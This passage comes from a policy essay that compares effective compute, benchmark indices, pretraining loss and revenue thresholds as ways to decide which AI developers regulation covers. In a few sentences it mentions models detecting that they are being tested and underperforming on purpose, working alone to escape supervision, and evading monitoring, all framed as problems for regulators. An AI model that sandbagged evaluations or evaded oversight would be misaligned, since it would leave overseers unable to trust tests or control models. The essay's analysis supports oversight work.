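A separate multiplier for each model would account for those differences. Suppose two companies each train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. The first company's methods are twice as efficient as those of the base year, and the second's are five times as efficient. The models' effective compute is then 8 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, and the threshold correctly flags only the second.

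The multipliers are hard to establish because they depend on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models of the same modern design, whose efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A statute would have to name the comparison model and the test used for the comparison.

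Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's life to take it, and companies could make their models underperform on purpose. Nobody can calculate effective compute reliably before training, so using it gives up one of the main advantages of counting operations. They think it is better suited to internal use by companies, whose staff can see how the model was built. To check a developer's multiplier, a regulator would first have to test the model's performance, and might as well set the threshold on the test result.

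## Benchmark scores and pretraining loss as screening tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems or an exam in graduate-level science. A law could set its threshold on the score instead of on compute. Predicting harm from compute takes three uncertain steps. A benchmark measures ability, so only the last step remains, from ability to harm. A benchmark threshold also stays as strict when training methods improve. If a developer learns to train the same model with a third of the compute, the model may drop below a compute threshold, but its score stays the same. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for big decisions, such as whether to release a model.

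Any single benchmark covers only a narrow range of skills and difficulty. Weak models all score near zero, and the best models all reach nearly full marks, often within a year or two.

### Many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get round this. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. The method comes from education, where examiners have to compare students who sat papers of different difficulty. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

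expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score about 25%, and a model at 150 about 72%. Software fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a model gets a high ability estimate by doing well on hard benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

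The result is an estimate, so a law would need a rule for models that score near the cut-off. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A cut-off at 155 would have exempted it, although the interval includes scores on both sides of 155. Epoch AI also updates the data periodically, so a model's score can change even if the model stays the same.

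A point on the index may not represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The spacing between scores depends on the formula's assumptions. Uneven spacing hardly affects a fixed cut-off, which depends only on ranking the models correctly, but it does affect a rule that raises the cut-off by a set number of points each year.

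Epoch AI assigns a value only to models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so some models have none. A benchmark threshold would also miss the specialised biological tools that compute thresholds miss, because a program that designs proteins can't answer questions in law or mathematics. It would miss a general model that nobody outside the company has tested, too, unless the law named someone to test it.

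A rule based on Epoch AI's index would also have to name the version. Anthropic has adapted Epoch's method for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, and the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scored 174 on the public index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026) and 179.4 on Anthropic's version, according to ifeng. A cut-off of 177 would therefore cover the model if the rule used Anthropic's version, but not if it used the public index.

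### Tests for a particular danger

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the public index draws on benchmarks in coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools), knowledge and writing. None of these categories specifically covers biological weapons or hacking, though coding overlaps with hacking. A hazard-specific test uses tasks that a person would have to do to cause the harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the most realistic kind a threat simulation. Novices attempt simulated versions of the core steps of, say, a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had much the same design. To screen hundreds of models, a regulator would need a cheaper test, such as written questions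 or automated hacking exercises.

Epoch AI has built a cyber version of its index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October *Epoch Brief* that on cybersecurity the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, scored about the same as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. Despite that lag, in a test that Bogaart and colleagues described three weeks later, an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached Firefox's more than 200 million users.

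This is a good argument for testing dangerous capabilities directly. The leading score on the general index rose by about 20 points in the year to November 2026, so a model six or seven months behind the leaders would be 10 to 12 points below the record. If GLM 5.3 lags that far on general ability too, a general cut-off set just below the record would miss it, even though it can demonstrably break into widely used software.

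Hazard-specific tests can only detect hazards that someone has already thought of. A regulator with excellent tests for biology and hacking will miss a model that is dangerous in another way, whereas a general score might at least flag it as unusually capable.

### How well general scores predict the rest

The main published comparisons are between general scores and other measures of ability, not harm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, contains the most useful one. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale and checks that scale against METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. Time horizons are relevant to loss of control because a model would presumably have to work alone for a long time to escape supervision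 and stay free.

The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had a time horizon and tested it on the rest. The combined scale explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for the same test, and they explained a median of 62%. Two popular ones, SWE-Bench Verified and LiveBench, did worse than guessing the average every time. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97%, but on only about ten models.

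If we assume, generously, that danger follows a bell curve and tracks the score as closely as time horizons do, a cut-off that flagged 65 of the 1,000 models in the example cohort would catch about 19 of the 20 hazardous ones. With the median single benchmark, it would catch about 14. With a correlation of 0.5, the invented figure used earlier for compute and risk, it would catch about 7. Benchmarks would therefore be a much better filter than compute if they did track danger this well.

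They probably don't, for two reasons. First, the models in the study ranged from quite weak to the best of 2025, and models that far apart are easy to rank, but a regulator has to separate models near the cut-off. If their abilities spanned only a third of that range and the errors stayed the same size, the variation that the score explains would shrink to a ninth, or 0.85 ÷ 9 = 0.094. The unexplained variation would still be 0.15, so R² would fall from 0.85 to 0.094 ÷ 0.244, or 0.39.

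The other reason is that a model's ability at long tasks does not measure how dangerous it is. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, ranked models on agent tasks and compared that ranking with the public index. The rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.84 across 74 models, and it was almost the same for programming and for mathematics. This is strong evidence that the two rankings measure the same thing, general ability, but it does not show that either measures danger. Hong and colleagues' trial showed that high benchmark scores in biology need not carry over to the laboratory.

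A single score also hides specialisation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's models showed the opposite pattern. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, refits the data with four separate abilities, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. A model trained mainly for hacking could therefore get a mediocre general score and still be very dangerous.

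### What distorts a score

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet, where developers get training data, so a model that has seen them can score well from memory. This mostly produces false positives. Suppose a tenth of the 931 unflagged harmless models in the example cohort had seen the questions in training and exceeded the cut-off as a result. The regulator would have 93 extra false alarms, specificity would fall from 95% to about 86%, and only 1 flag in 10 would be correct, instead of 1 in 4. A regulator who raised the cut-off to compensate would then start missing hazardous models that had not seen the questions.

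Errors in benchmarks can raise or lower scores. When Epoch AI reviewed benchmarks for its October newsletter, it verified one, graded three as flawed and lacked the information to judge four others.

Saturation, when the best models all score near the maximum, affects the top of the scale, where the dangerous models are likely to be. By the formula above, a model at 165 on the index should score about 98% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 175 nearly 100%. This ten-point gap on the index changes the score by less than two percentage points, whereas lower on the scale a gap of the same size changes it by 47. If danger begins at 175, a cut-off of 95% on ARC-AGI catches the dangerous models along with many weaker ones, which reduces specificity. Raising the cut-off to 99.5% makes the result depend on a few questions, some of which may have wrong answers in the key, so sensitivity falls too.

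An index can avoid saturation as long as people keep adding harder tests, but that is getting difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Another LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, points out that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releases partly by showing that the risk is below some limit, which a test that every model passes can't show. The post suggests scoring models on unsolved problems. Such a test would be hard to saturate, but the score would depend on luck and on which problems people chose.

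Leaked questions inflate a model's score, but weak prompting and tools lower it. An evaluator who gives a model poor instructions, too little time or no way to run its own code will underestimate it, which can produce false negatives. If 4 of the 16 hazardous models that the strict cut-off catches scored below it for this reason, sensitivity would drop from 80% to 60%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by making two sets of forecasts. The paper first tested six ways of predicting AI agents' performance against known results. According to a summary by Apollo Research, it then used general ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks, including the hacking test Cybench, with separate forecasts for agents with lightly and heavily optimised tools and prompts.

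The same problem makes comparisons between companies unfair. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2. According to ifeng, however, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. If a law let developers run their own tests, they would tend to understate their models' scores instead, because a company that wants to stay below a cut-off has no reason to find the best configuration.

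Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or perform below its ability. Either would hide a dangerous ability and lower the test's sensitivity. This is the worst of these errors for a screening test because it would be most likely in the most capable models, whereas the other errors are unrelated to whether a model has a dangerous ability.

### Scores arrive late

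Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it, but they can't run a benchmark until they have a model to test, or get a final score until the model is finished. They can test unfinished versions during training, but those scores may understate the final model's ability, because much of a modern model's ability comes from reinforcement learning near the end.

A company may already be using a model by the time the model has a public score. According to ifeng, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, which scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on its version of the index. The September model was stronger than Fable 5.2 and was still unreleased in early December. The November model was the strongest in internal use at Anthropic and scored almost seven points above anything the public could test. A threshold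 based on public scores would have flagged none of the three.

### A cut-off one year later

Suppose a legislature had adopted an index cut-off of 150 in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Assume for simplicity that developers had released 20 serious models that year, one at each point from 135 to 154. The rule would flag the five models scoring 150 or higher.

A year later, the top score has risen 20 points to 174. If the next 20 models have the same spread, they score from 155 to 174 and the rule flags every one. As with compute, whether that makes the rule obsolete depends on the definition of "hazardous".

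| Definition of "hazardous" | Flags that are correct, November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the year's five best models | 5 of 5 | 5 of 20 |
| Ability of 150 or more | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Ability of 165 or more | 0 of 5 | 10 of 20 |

Under the relative definition, the rule no longer distinguishes hazardous models from the rest. Under the absolute definitions, it catches every hazardous model in both years, whereas a fixed compute threshold would have begun to miss some. However, the regulator has four times as many models to deal with.

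The legislature could raise the cut-off each year, but it would have to guess by how much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured a gain equivalent to roughly 13 points a year on the current scale. Raising the cut-off by 13 points, to 163, would flag 12 of the new models, 7 more than intended. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a schedule based on past growth can be badly wrong within one or two revisions.

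### Official work on capability cut-offs

No law or bill in the table of thresholds sets a benchmark score. Governments have come closer in statements. Koessler and colleagues recount that ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul declared that they intended to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. Sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds, which they could define by capability, estimated risk, or in other ways. Several have since done so, and Anthropic's two biological-weapons thresholds are examples.

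The EU's AI Act goes furthest in considering benchmarks. Its Annex XIII lists what the European Commission must consider when it decides whether to add a model below the compute threshold to the systemic-risk category. Besides size, data and compute, the list includes benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do: how many tasks it handles without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. The annex sets no threshold for any of these. Its only firm threshold is for reach. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

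Because either route is enough to classify a model, Annex XIII can only add to the sensitivity of the compute rule. How much it adds depends on whether the Commission notices models below the compute threshold, since nobody has to run benchmarks on them and report the results.

Scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre have worked on categorising general-purpose models by their measured abilities and on how far safety benchmarks can reveal systemic risk. A cut-off for high-impact capabilities would be awkward to write, because the act defines them relative to the most advanced models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, and by 11 November the record was 174, eight points higher. By then, a cut-off five points below the record would have excluded the model, while one ten points below would still have included it.

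### Pretraining loss, the third candidate

Loss is available earlier than a benchmark score and is more closely related to ability than compute is. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each word or word-piece that could come next. Its loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 0.11 if it was 90%. The model's loss is the average over a long text. Lower is better, so a threshold on loss would flag the models below it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely words.

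On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure. He argued that intelligence comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a huge body of text, and that most AI methods only harness it, so developers should track progress in prediction. He published OpenAI's figures, even though competitors would learn from them where the company stood. Under his plan, as Kaplan summarises it, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring what its models do.

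According to ifeng, Pachocki favors pretraining loss because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and can provide warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. He adds that a company can measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins. These are all good properties in a screening test, especially the last, which partly solves the timing problem.

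Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published his company's pretraining losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Figures that ifeng took from the two companies' charts show the size of that addition.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
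|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's loss barely moved while the score rose by 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public index. If "hazardous" means scoring above 140, a cut-off at 0.89 would have produced one false positive (GPT-4.5) and two false negatives (o1 and o3) among four models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes from the longer series that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining.

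The table also shows why laboratories' loss values can't be compared. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, and that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. OpenAI, for example, used code from its own software that it had kept out of training. Claude's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, which therefore doesn't mean that Claude is three times better at prediction.

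A model's average loss also depends on how it divides up text. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 200 over the same page. If one divides the page into 250 pieces and the other into 200, their average losses per piece are 0.80 and 1.00. Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A regulator could fix the units by measuring loss per character and could test every model on the same secret text, but it would still have to choose the text's subject. A model trained heavily on code would look strong on OpenAI's test and perhaps ordinary on a page of biology.

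The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a developer could easily game a limit on loss. According to ifeng, he lists several ways to raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. A developer could change how it shrinks the adjustments to the model at the end of training, add other objectives alongside prediction, switch to a method that doesn't predict the next word, or let its training data drift away from the format of the test. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the company would lose little by doing any of this. To lower its score on a capability index, by contrast, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that auditors could find.

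I find this persuasive against a hard limit and less so against a filter.

A company would make some effort to avoid a rule that stopped its next model, but it would have much less to gain from distorting its loss figure if a low loss only led evaluators to look more closely.

The third drawback of a limit on loss is that companies could respond by taking a smaller, cheaper base model and applying far more reinforcement learning to it. Kaplan thinks this route is more dangerous, because training amplifies any mistake in how a company rewards its models. As evidence, he gave misbehaviour scores from automated tests of four recent Claude models that went through later training together. The scores fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He rightly called this evidence preliminary, since Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being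 tested. He also conceded that, as OpenAI has found, models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning and are therefore harder to monitor.

The relationship between loss and ability may not be stable either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. If regulators had set a loss threshold one year ahead of the frontier at the old rate, models would have reached it in about seven weeks at the new rate. According to ifeng's account of the analysis, general capability scores did not speed up as much. Mowshowitz mentions a suspicion that the acceleration is a measurement artefact. He doubts it, but OpenAI admits that it measured loss on a small amount of text.

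There is also a theoretical objection. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model of the usual design predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. The model with lower perplexity is therefore not always the more accurate one. The proof doesn't show that such sequences are common, so this is a much smaller worry than the missing reinforcement learning.

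Even so, loss is probably a better guide to ability than compute. According to ifeng's report, Kaplan says algorithms have improved so fast that a model's loss reflects its ability far better than its total training compute does. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run. He would keep loss as an early warning and add post-training capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would test unreleased models. He also supports a pause of some days between finishing a new frontier model and using it for AI research, which would give evaluators time to score the model first.

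## Revenue and company size as a screening test

The American laws use revenue alongside compute. Unlike compute, benchmark scores and pretraining loss, revenue describes only the company, not its models. A developer that signs a big customer can cross the revenue threshold without changing its models.

Legislators had decent reasons for using revenue anyway. Writing a risk framework and keeping it up to date might occupy much of a start-up's staff, while a company with $500 million in sales could easily afford the work. Caputo (2025) describes the appeal of putting the burden on the big companies best able to bear it, though he doubts that rules built around pretraining will last. Revenue is also convenient because a company knows on 1 January roughly what it earned last year, and its auditors check the figure. Outsiders can check it too if the company is listed on a stock exchange, but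 private companies usually don't publish their accounts.

A compute threshold already spares most small firms. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a compute rule exempts developers who can't pay for them. The revenue line therefore makes a difference only for the unusual companies that can afford such a run but sell less than $500 million a year. There will be more of these companies as computing gets cheaper.

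### From $100 million to $500 million

Until July 2025, California's SB 53 had no revenue test. It covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill's author agreed to add a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The figure came from a proposal for transparency rules that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

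The committee presented the revenue test as an answer to experts who had called compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to cover. This was odd, because the same experts had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that such thresholds could miss small but influential developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. They could also catch huge companies in other industries that were only trying out AI, since total revenue includes business unrelated to AI.

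On 5 September, legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no separate reason for the number. The same amendments removed the independent audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weakened after the technology industry lobbied against it.

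In September, legislators made the bill stricter in one way by adding the lighter tier of duties for companies with a frontier model and modest revenue. Under the July version, a developer below the revenue line would have had no duties.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which were among the opponents, told the committee that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and they quoted the experts' warning about DeepSeek. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models. Neither analysis contains any evidence that revenue predicts capability in this way. The $500 million figure looks like the result of bargaining rather than an estimate of which companies have hazardous models.

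The yearly review won't necessarily fix this. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend updates that keep the definition of a large developer focused on "well-resourced" companies. Officials therefore have to look for wealthy companies, which are easier to identify than dangerous ones but aren't necessarily the same ones. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still listed which companies to cover as an open design question. A week later, the Governor of California published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. If legislators took that wording literally, revenue would no longer determine who has to meet the baseline.

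### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the company is the right thing to regulate because much of the danger comes from what it does, not from any single model. This is the best argument for looking at the company, and it has little to do with sparing small firms. Ball is the policy writer who had criticised compute thresholds the year before, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor.

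They compare banks with drug companies. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug changes little after it ships. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so much of banking law applies to the bank as a whole. They think AI developers are more like banks, because developers keep changing their models, connecting them to new tools and using them for new work inside the company.

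Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, such as a capable agent that lacks secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Regulators who assess models one at a time could clear both.

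Regulating companies also avoids some awkward definitions. A compute rule has to specify whether failed training runs count and how to treat a small model whose design a larger model discovered. If the rule applied to companies instead, the developer could report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or uses, and nobody would need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one.

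Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if a rule applies only to models with proven dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid it by not testing for those abilities. A rule based on company size doesn't give developers this reason to avoid testing, because its duties apply whatever the tests find.

They concede that they have no very good answer to the main objection, which is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They suggest a separate regime for these companies if there are few enough to manage, and otherwise heavy investment in protecting infrastructure. But they maintain that the leading companies would need special oversight even if these abilities did spread.

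This argument is good on what the duties should be but weaker on how to identify the companies, because a regulator can require a company-wide risk framework and still use a model's compute to decide who must write one. Ball and Ramakrishnan call that combination a sensible intermediate step, and California adopted roughly the same approach two months later. They also prefer to measure size by research and development spending rather than revenue. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

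### Other ways to measure size

Spending on AI research is a better screening criterion than revenue because it distinguishes an AI developer from a supermarket chain and rises before a model exists, whereas revenue usually comes after. However, accountants have more discretion over what counts as AI research than over what counts as a sale. The federal FRONTIER Act requires both AI spending and revenue, so it would miss a laboratory that spends billions on AI but sells nothing.

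A proposed California ballot initiative used a longer list. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would have treated a company as large if it met at least two of six conditions:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion of capital raised for AI
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
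- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services
- training runs above 10^26 operations
- more than 500 employees working on AI

Besides meeting the size test, a company would have had to do substantial AI research in California and control a system above a capability threshold set by a new state commission. Until the commission set that threshold, a system could have qualified by compute, by passing professional exams in three fields, or by working alone on complex tasks for more than 48 hours. Systems with openly licensed weights would have been exempt, although a company would have had to assess the risks before releasing them.

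The initiative was not on the November ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly recovered from the companies. The proponent, Alexander Oldham, had withdrawn the measure by 26 February, according to Hackeling's (2026) memo to county election officials, *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection*.

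The two-of-six rule is still worth copying because a laboratory with no customers could meet it through its valuation and the capital it has raised, and the outcome would not depend on any single figure.

### Companies on the wrong side of the line

The table lists some real developers, with figures from the dates shown. Most of the compute totals are calculated from the developer's published figures, at six operations per parameter per token.

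| Developer | Size | Model and training compute | Above $500 million? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, April 2025 | About $3 billion raised, no product | None published | No | Unknown |
| xAI, 2025 | About $500 million of revenue expected that year | Grok 3, above 10^26 | Borderline alone, yes with affiliates | Yes |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | Backed by a hedge fund, accounts private | V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | Unknown | No |
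| Technology Innovation Institute, 2023 | Funded by the Abu Dhabi government | Falcon 180B, 3.8 × 10^24 | Probably not | No |
| Meta, 2024 | About $165 billion of revenue | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Bloomberg, 2023 | More than $10 billion of revenue | BloombergGPT, 1.7 × 10^23 | Yes | No |

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest potential false negative. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it to build a superintelligent system without selling other products first. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, so $3 billion would rent enough computing for more than forty runs of that size. A company like this could train a hazardous model while earning no revenue.

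DeepSeek is a weaker example than the business groups suggested, because its V3 model used about a thirtieth of the American compute threshold and would not have come under the law even without the revenue test. The same is true of Falcon 180B, which came from a state-funded institute that doesn't depend on sales. Both developers also published their models' weights, which makes revenue even less informative, because anyone can run an open-weight model and its developer may earn very little even if millions of people use it.

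xAI shows why the small print matters. Its own sales in 2025 were expected to be close to the line, but California counts the revenue of a developer "together with its affiliates", and in March 2025 xAI merged with the social network X, which had revenue in the billions. Without the affiliates clause, the company might have landed in the lighter tier.

A rule based on revenue alone would produce false positives. It would flag Bloomberg, which trained a respectable language model for finance with almost 600 times less compute than the American threshold, along with every Fortune 1000 company that trains any model at all. The American laws avoid this because they cover only companies that also develop a frontier model.

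Revenue figures are also out of date in a fast-growing industry. Anthropic has given its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) as about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion by August. Amodei has put it at about $100 million a year earlier. If sales grew at a steady rate through 2024, the total for that calendar year was:

($1,000 million − $100 million) ÷ ln(10) ≈ $390 million

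If California's law had been in force in 2025, Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers, might have spent the whole year in the lighter tier. The original $100 million threshold would have caught it. By the time the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic was far above both thresholds, but another company could grow just as fast. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would reduce the delay in catching such a company because it also covers planned spending.

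### "And" rules and "or" rules

California's stricter duties follow an "and" rule, applying only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. An "or" rule would apply them to developers that exceed either one.

In the example cohort, the strict compute cut-off flags 16 of the 20 hazardous models and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Suppose firms above the revenue line made 12 of the flagged hazardous models and 20 of the flagged harmless ones. The "and" rule, which requires both compute and revenue to exceed their cut-offs, reduces the number of flagged models from 65 to 32. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, and specificity rises from 95% to 98%.

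The results of the "or" rule also depend on who made the 935 models below the compute cut-off. Suppose firms above the revenue line made 2 of the 4 hazardous models and 250 of the 931 harmless ones, since big companies train a lot of small models.

| Rule | Hazardous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 16 | 49 | 80% | 95% | 25% |
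| Revenue only | 14 | 270 | 70% | 72% | 5% |
| Compute *and* revenue | 12 | 20 | 60% | 98% | 38% |
| Compute *or* revenue | 18 | 299 | 90% | 69% | 6% |

These numbers are invented, but the direction of the changes doesn't depend on them. Adding a condition with "and" can only remove flags, so it can never raise sensitivity, while adding one with "or" can only add flags, so it can never raise specificity. Legislators who worry that a compute threshold misses dangerous models therefore can't fix this by also requiring a minimum revenue, even if that requirement is sensible for other reasons.

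The sensitivity of the "and" rule depends on which companies make the hazardous models. If the leading companies make nearly all of them, the revenue threshold removes little besides false alarms. If the share made by the companies behind them grows, the rule will lose sensitivity even if the compute threshold keeps pace with cheaper training.

Because California's law has two tiers, the developers of the 4 hazardous models that drop out must still report serious incidents and publish a short report at release. But that report doesn't have to include a risk assessment, so the state might not learn that a model was hazardous until something went wrong.

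A rule that requires any two of six signs falls between an "or" rule and an "and" rule. A company can lack some of the signs and still qualify, as under an "or" rule, but a single high figure isn't enough. Nobody has measured how such a rule would perform, and several of the signs overlap. For example, a company with a high valuation has usually raised a lot of capital, so meeting both conditions is weaker evidence than meeting two independent ones.

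### Staying just below the line

A size threshold gives companies a reason to stay small, or at least to look small. The best-known evidence comes from France, where a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and follow stricter rules on mass layoffs. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). They found that firms cluster just below 50 employees and that their number drops sharply at the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. They estimated that the rules imposed a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

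Some of that bunching may come from firms under-reporting their size. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier found in 2010 that the bunching was much weaker in employers' payroll declarations than in their tax data. This matters to a regulator because a firm that under-reports its size escapes the rules without giving up any growth.

American banks provide similar evidence. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further requirements on those with more than $50 billion. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao estimated the cost of these rules from the bunching of banks just below the thresholds. They found that the costs were substantial but well below what the banks claimed.

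AI developers probably won't hold down their sales to avoid California's current law. A company whose revenue jumps from $200 million to $2 billion in a year crosses the $500 million threshold without ever reporting a figure near it. To stay under the threshold, it would have to turn away $1.5 billion of business, and it would avoid only some reporting duties and fines of at most $1 million per violation. A French firm with 49 employees gives up much less when it avoids the rules that start at 50 by not hiring one more person. Complying with the California law may also require few changes, since Anthropic told the legislature that it and many other frontier companies already followed most of the practices in the bill.

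Companies would have more reason to avoid stricter duties, such as the annual audits in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the ballot initiative's much heavier rules might lead companies to change their research or investment in California, but called this uncertain.

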